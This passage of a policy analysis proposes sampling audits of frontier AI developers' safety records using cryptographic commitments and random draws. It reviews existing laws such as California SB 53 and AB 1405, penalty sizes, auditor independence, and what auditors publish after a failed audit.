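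| 2, moderate | Several months; samples of test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, processes and safety-related messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
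| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. According to the paper, level 1 was achievable at the time of writing, and level 2 was likely to follow in early to mid-2026 with some investment. Levels 3 and 4 might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon.

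At level 2, the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and examine release checklists and decision records. They assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. With committed records and a public random draw, they would replace the first assumption with a calculated bound for the committed set. They would still rely partly on the second, since staff could falsify or omit records before the commitment.

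*Frontier AI Auditing* lists random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure at the highest levels of assurance, along with compute accounting and protected channels and cash rewards for whistleblowers. Tamper-evident logging appears at level 4, where it covers the company's whole infrastructure and uses software formally proved correct. A quarterly Merkle root over the safety files is far less ambitious and needs no new hardware, so a level 2 auditor could ask for one now.

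The sampling audit would use much of a level 2 budget. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the 790 hours estimated for one quarter's records would cost about $237,000, or $950,000 a year. An auditor with $1 million would have little left for other work, such as testing the models independently. Sampling fewer routine records, or auditing them only twice a year, would free some of the money.

The paper names completeness as one of three obstacles to the higher levels, along with continuous monitoring and the tension between transparency and security. Completeness is hard to establish because a small act can have large consequences. Staff can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper proposes rewarding people who report omissions and using accounting methods that limit how much computing remains unexplained.

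An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the developer. Developers maintain many versions of their models, including research models and versions adapted for particular customers, and may offer the best-behaved one for inspection. If a developer committed only the records of its main public model, even faultless sampling could miss a riskier internal version. The rules should therefore require records for every model the developer runs.

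### Which existing rules could carry the audit

Six recent laws and agreements come closest to providing a legal basis for these audits. None is known to require developers to publish a cryptographic commitment to their safety records in advance.

| Rule | Record-keeping | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Not required |
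| California AB 1405 | Auditors keep their evidence for ten years | Regulated, but not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Detailed test records in the 2025 text | None known |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not specified here beyond what an audit needs | Annual audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Safety documentation, for ten years after release | External evaluators, where available |
| White House accord | None known | Promised, but voluntary |

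SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This gives an auditor a public rule to check records against. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the state's Attorney General enforces a civil penalty, which the act caps at $1 million per violation.

If a developer keeps its gains from a violation, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $1 million times P, the probability of detection. That limit is $40,000 if a plain draw has to find one bad approval, and $800,000 if the auditor opens every approval and recognises 80% of the bad ones. An early release of a frontier model is probably worth much more, so most of the deterrent would have to come from customers, investors and insurers. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines for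 providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. With an 80% chance of detection, that fine would deter violations worth up to $480 million if the company expected to pay it in full.

California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, a sampling audit of framework records would probably qualify. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, nor does it give auditors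 the right to demand files.

The law requires the auditor to report whether the developer followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope. The report must also describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access, which would include a refusal to open selected records. The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. For a sampling audit, these would include the roots, the random values, the proofs and at least some of the opened records. The auditor would therefore hold the developer's secrets for that whole period, unless regulations allowed it to keep only the proofs while the developer stored the records and salts. That arrangement would be fairly safe because the commitment would let the auditor detect any later changes to the records.

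New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version passed by the legislature in 2025 required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and to retain them while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. A retention rule like the 2025 one would help an auditor repeat tests, but a developer could still edit the records before anyone asked for them.

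Illinois's SB 315 is the most promising of the American laws because it requires annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028. An auditor appointed under it could include a cryptographic commitment and a random draw in the terms of engagement. A developer that disliked these terms could look for a less demanding auditor, so the requirement would work better in a state regulation or an industry standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms for the same reason.

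The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. Its safety chapter asks signatories to document their evaluations, safeguards and main risk decisions, and to give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Signatories also need independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed Meta and the Chinese companies among those that had not signed. The AI Office could ask signatories to send it a root every quarter without seeing any more records than it does now.

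In September 2026 six American technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. A company could still adopt cryptographic commitments on its own to show that its external auditor had chosen files freely.

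To support the whole procedure, any of these rules would need to add:

- a date by which each developer must publish its root, and a registered signing key;
- a list of the events that staff must record, and a period for keeping both records and salts;
- a right for the auditor to open every selected record, and the records it cites, by a deadline;
- a power to obtain outside evidence, such as cloud bills, to look for missing records.

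The penalty for refusing to produce a record should also be at least as large as the penalty for the worst breach the record could contain. Otherwise a developer facing a large fine for a forged approval could lose the record and pay a smaller fine instead. Omitting a record should carry an even higher penalty because omissions are harder to find. If an audit detects 80% of bad approvals but only 10% of missing ones, the penalty for a missing approval must be eight times as large to give the same expected loss.

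### Who draws the sample and who pays

The beacon's value determines which records are drawn, and the auditor runs the drawing program. The regulator, or a body that oversees auditors, should set the sample size, the classes of records and the beacon round before the quarter closes. If the developer and its hired auditor set these terms themselves, they could agree on a sample too small to find many problems.

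Audited companies usually pay their auditors, which gives an auditor that wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "rubber stamping" of the kind that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but finds little evidence on how well these arrangements work and doesn't choose between them. Its third level requires payment from a source other than the audited company.

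A levy seems the simplest choice for a sampling audit because the work is similar for every developer. Auditing six developers at $950,000 each would cost $5.7 million a year and require about 12 full-time auditors, two for each developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so recruitment is possible but would take staff from other evaluations.

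AB 1405 allows developers to pay their auditors a reasonable fee. It bars auditors from assessing their own work or having financial interests that would impair their independence, and a person who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months cannot work on its audit. The final text forbids auditors to seek a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there soon afterwards. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Accountants can follow their own professional standards instead.

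Somebody should also check the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The commitment strengthens this check because the second auditor can verify that it is reading the same 200 records as the first. If the first auditor knowingly passed two bad records, a second auditor who reads a random 20 of the 200 has a 0.19 probability of finding at least one of them. The deterrence condition also applies to the auditor. If it loses the client when caught, losing its accreditation must cost it at least 4.3 times what it gained by being lenient.

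### What to publish after a failure

The rules should set out the consequences before the sample is drawn, because a developer cannot otherwise predict its losses. They should also distinguish carelessness from fraud, so that 25 clerical errors do not hide one forgery. The following scale is a suggestion, not an existing rule.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wrong date or missing field, with no sign of intent | The developer corrects it in a new record; the auditor counts it as bad |
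| Selected record not opened by the deadline | The auditor counts it as bad, and the penalty for the worst possible breach applies |
| Release approved in breach of the framework | Investigation of that release, recovery of the gains, a fine |
| Falsified score or signature | Referral to prosecutors, and a new sample from earlier quarters |
| No record of an event that the rules cover | The highest fine, unless the developer reported the gap before the draw |

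The exception in the last row gives staff a reason to admit a missing record early. If a developer discovers in August that nobody wrote up an incident in June, it should gain more by reporting the gap than by hoping the auditor has no trace of the incident.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. AB 1405 requires only that the auditor give its report to the developer. A California developer that failed an audit could therefore keep the report private unless another rule or its contract with the auditor required publication.

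In a sampling audit, the auditor can publish more than a summary without revealing what the records contain. The report could give the result for each selected position, the number of failures of each type, and the developer's reply. The content of a bad record could stay confidential during an investigation, but the auditor should still disclose the failure. If the publication date is fixed, outsiders can also tell from a missing report that something has gone wrong.

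If a record shows a continuing danger, such as a model in use whose safeguards failed a test, the auditor should tell the regulator at once rather than wait for that date. It would need legal protection to do so, because the developer might sue over a mistaken warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited immunity for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.
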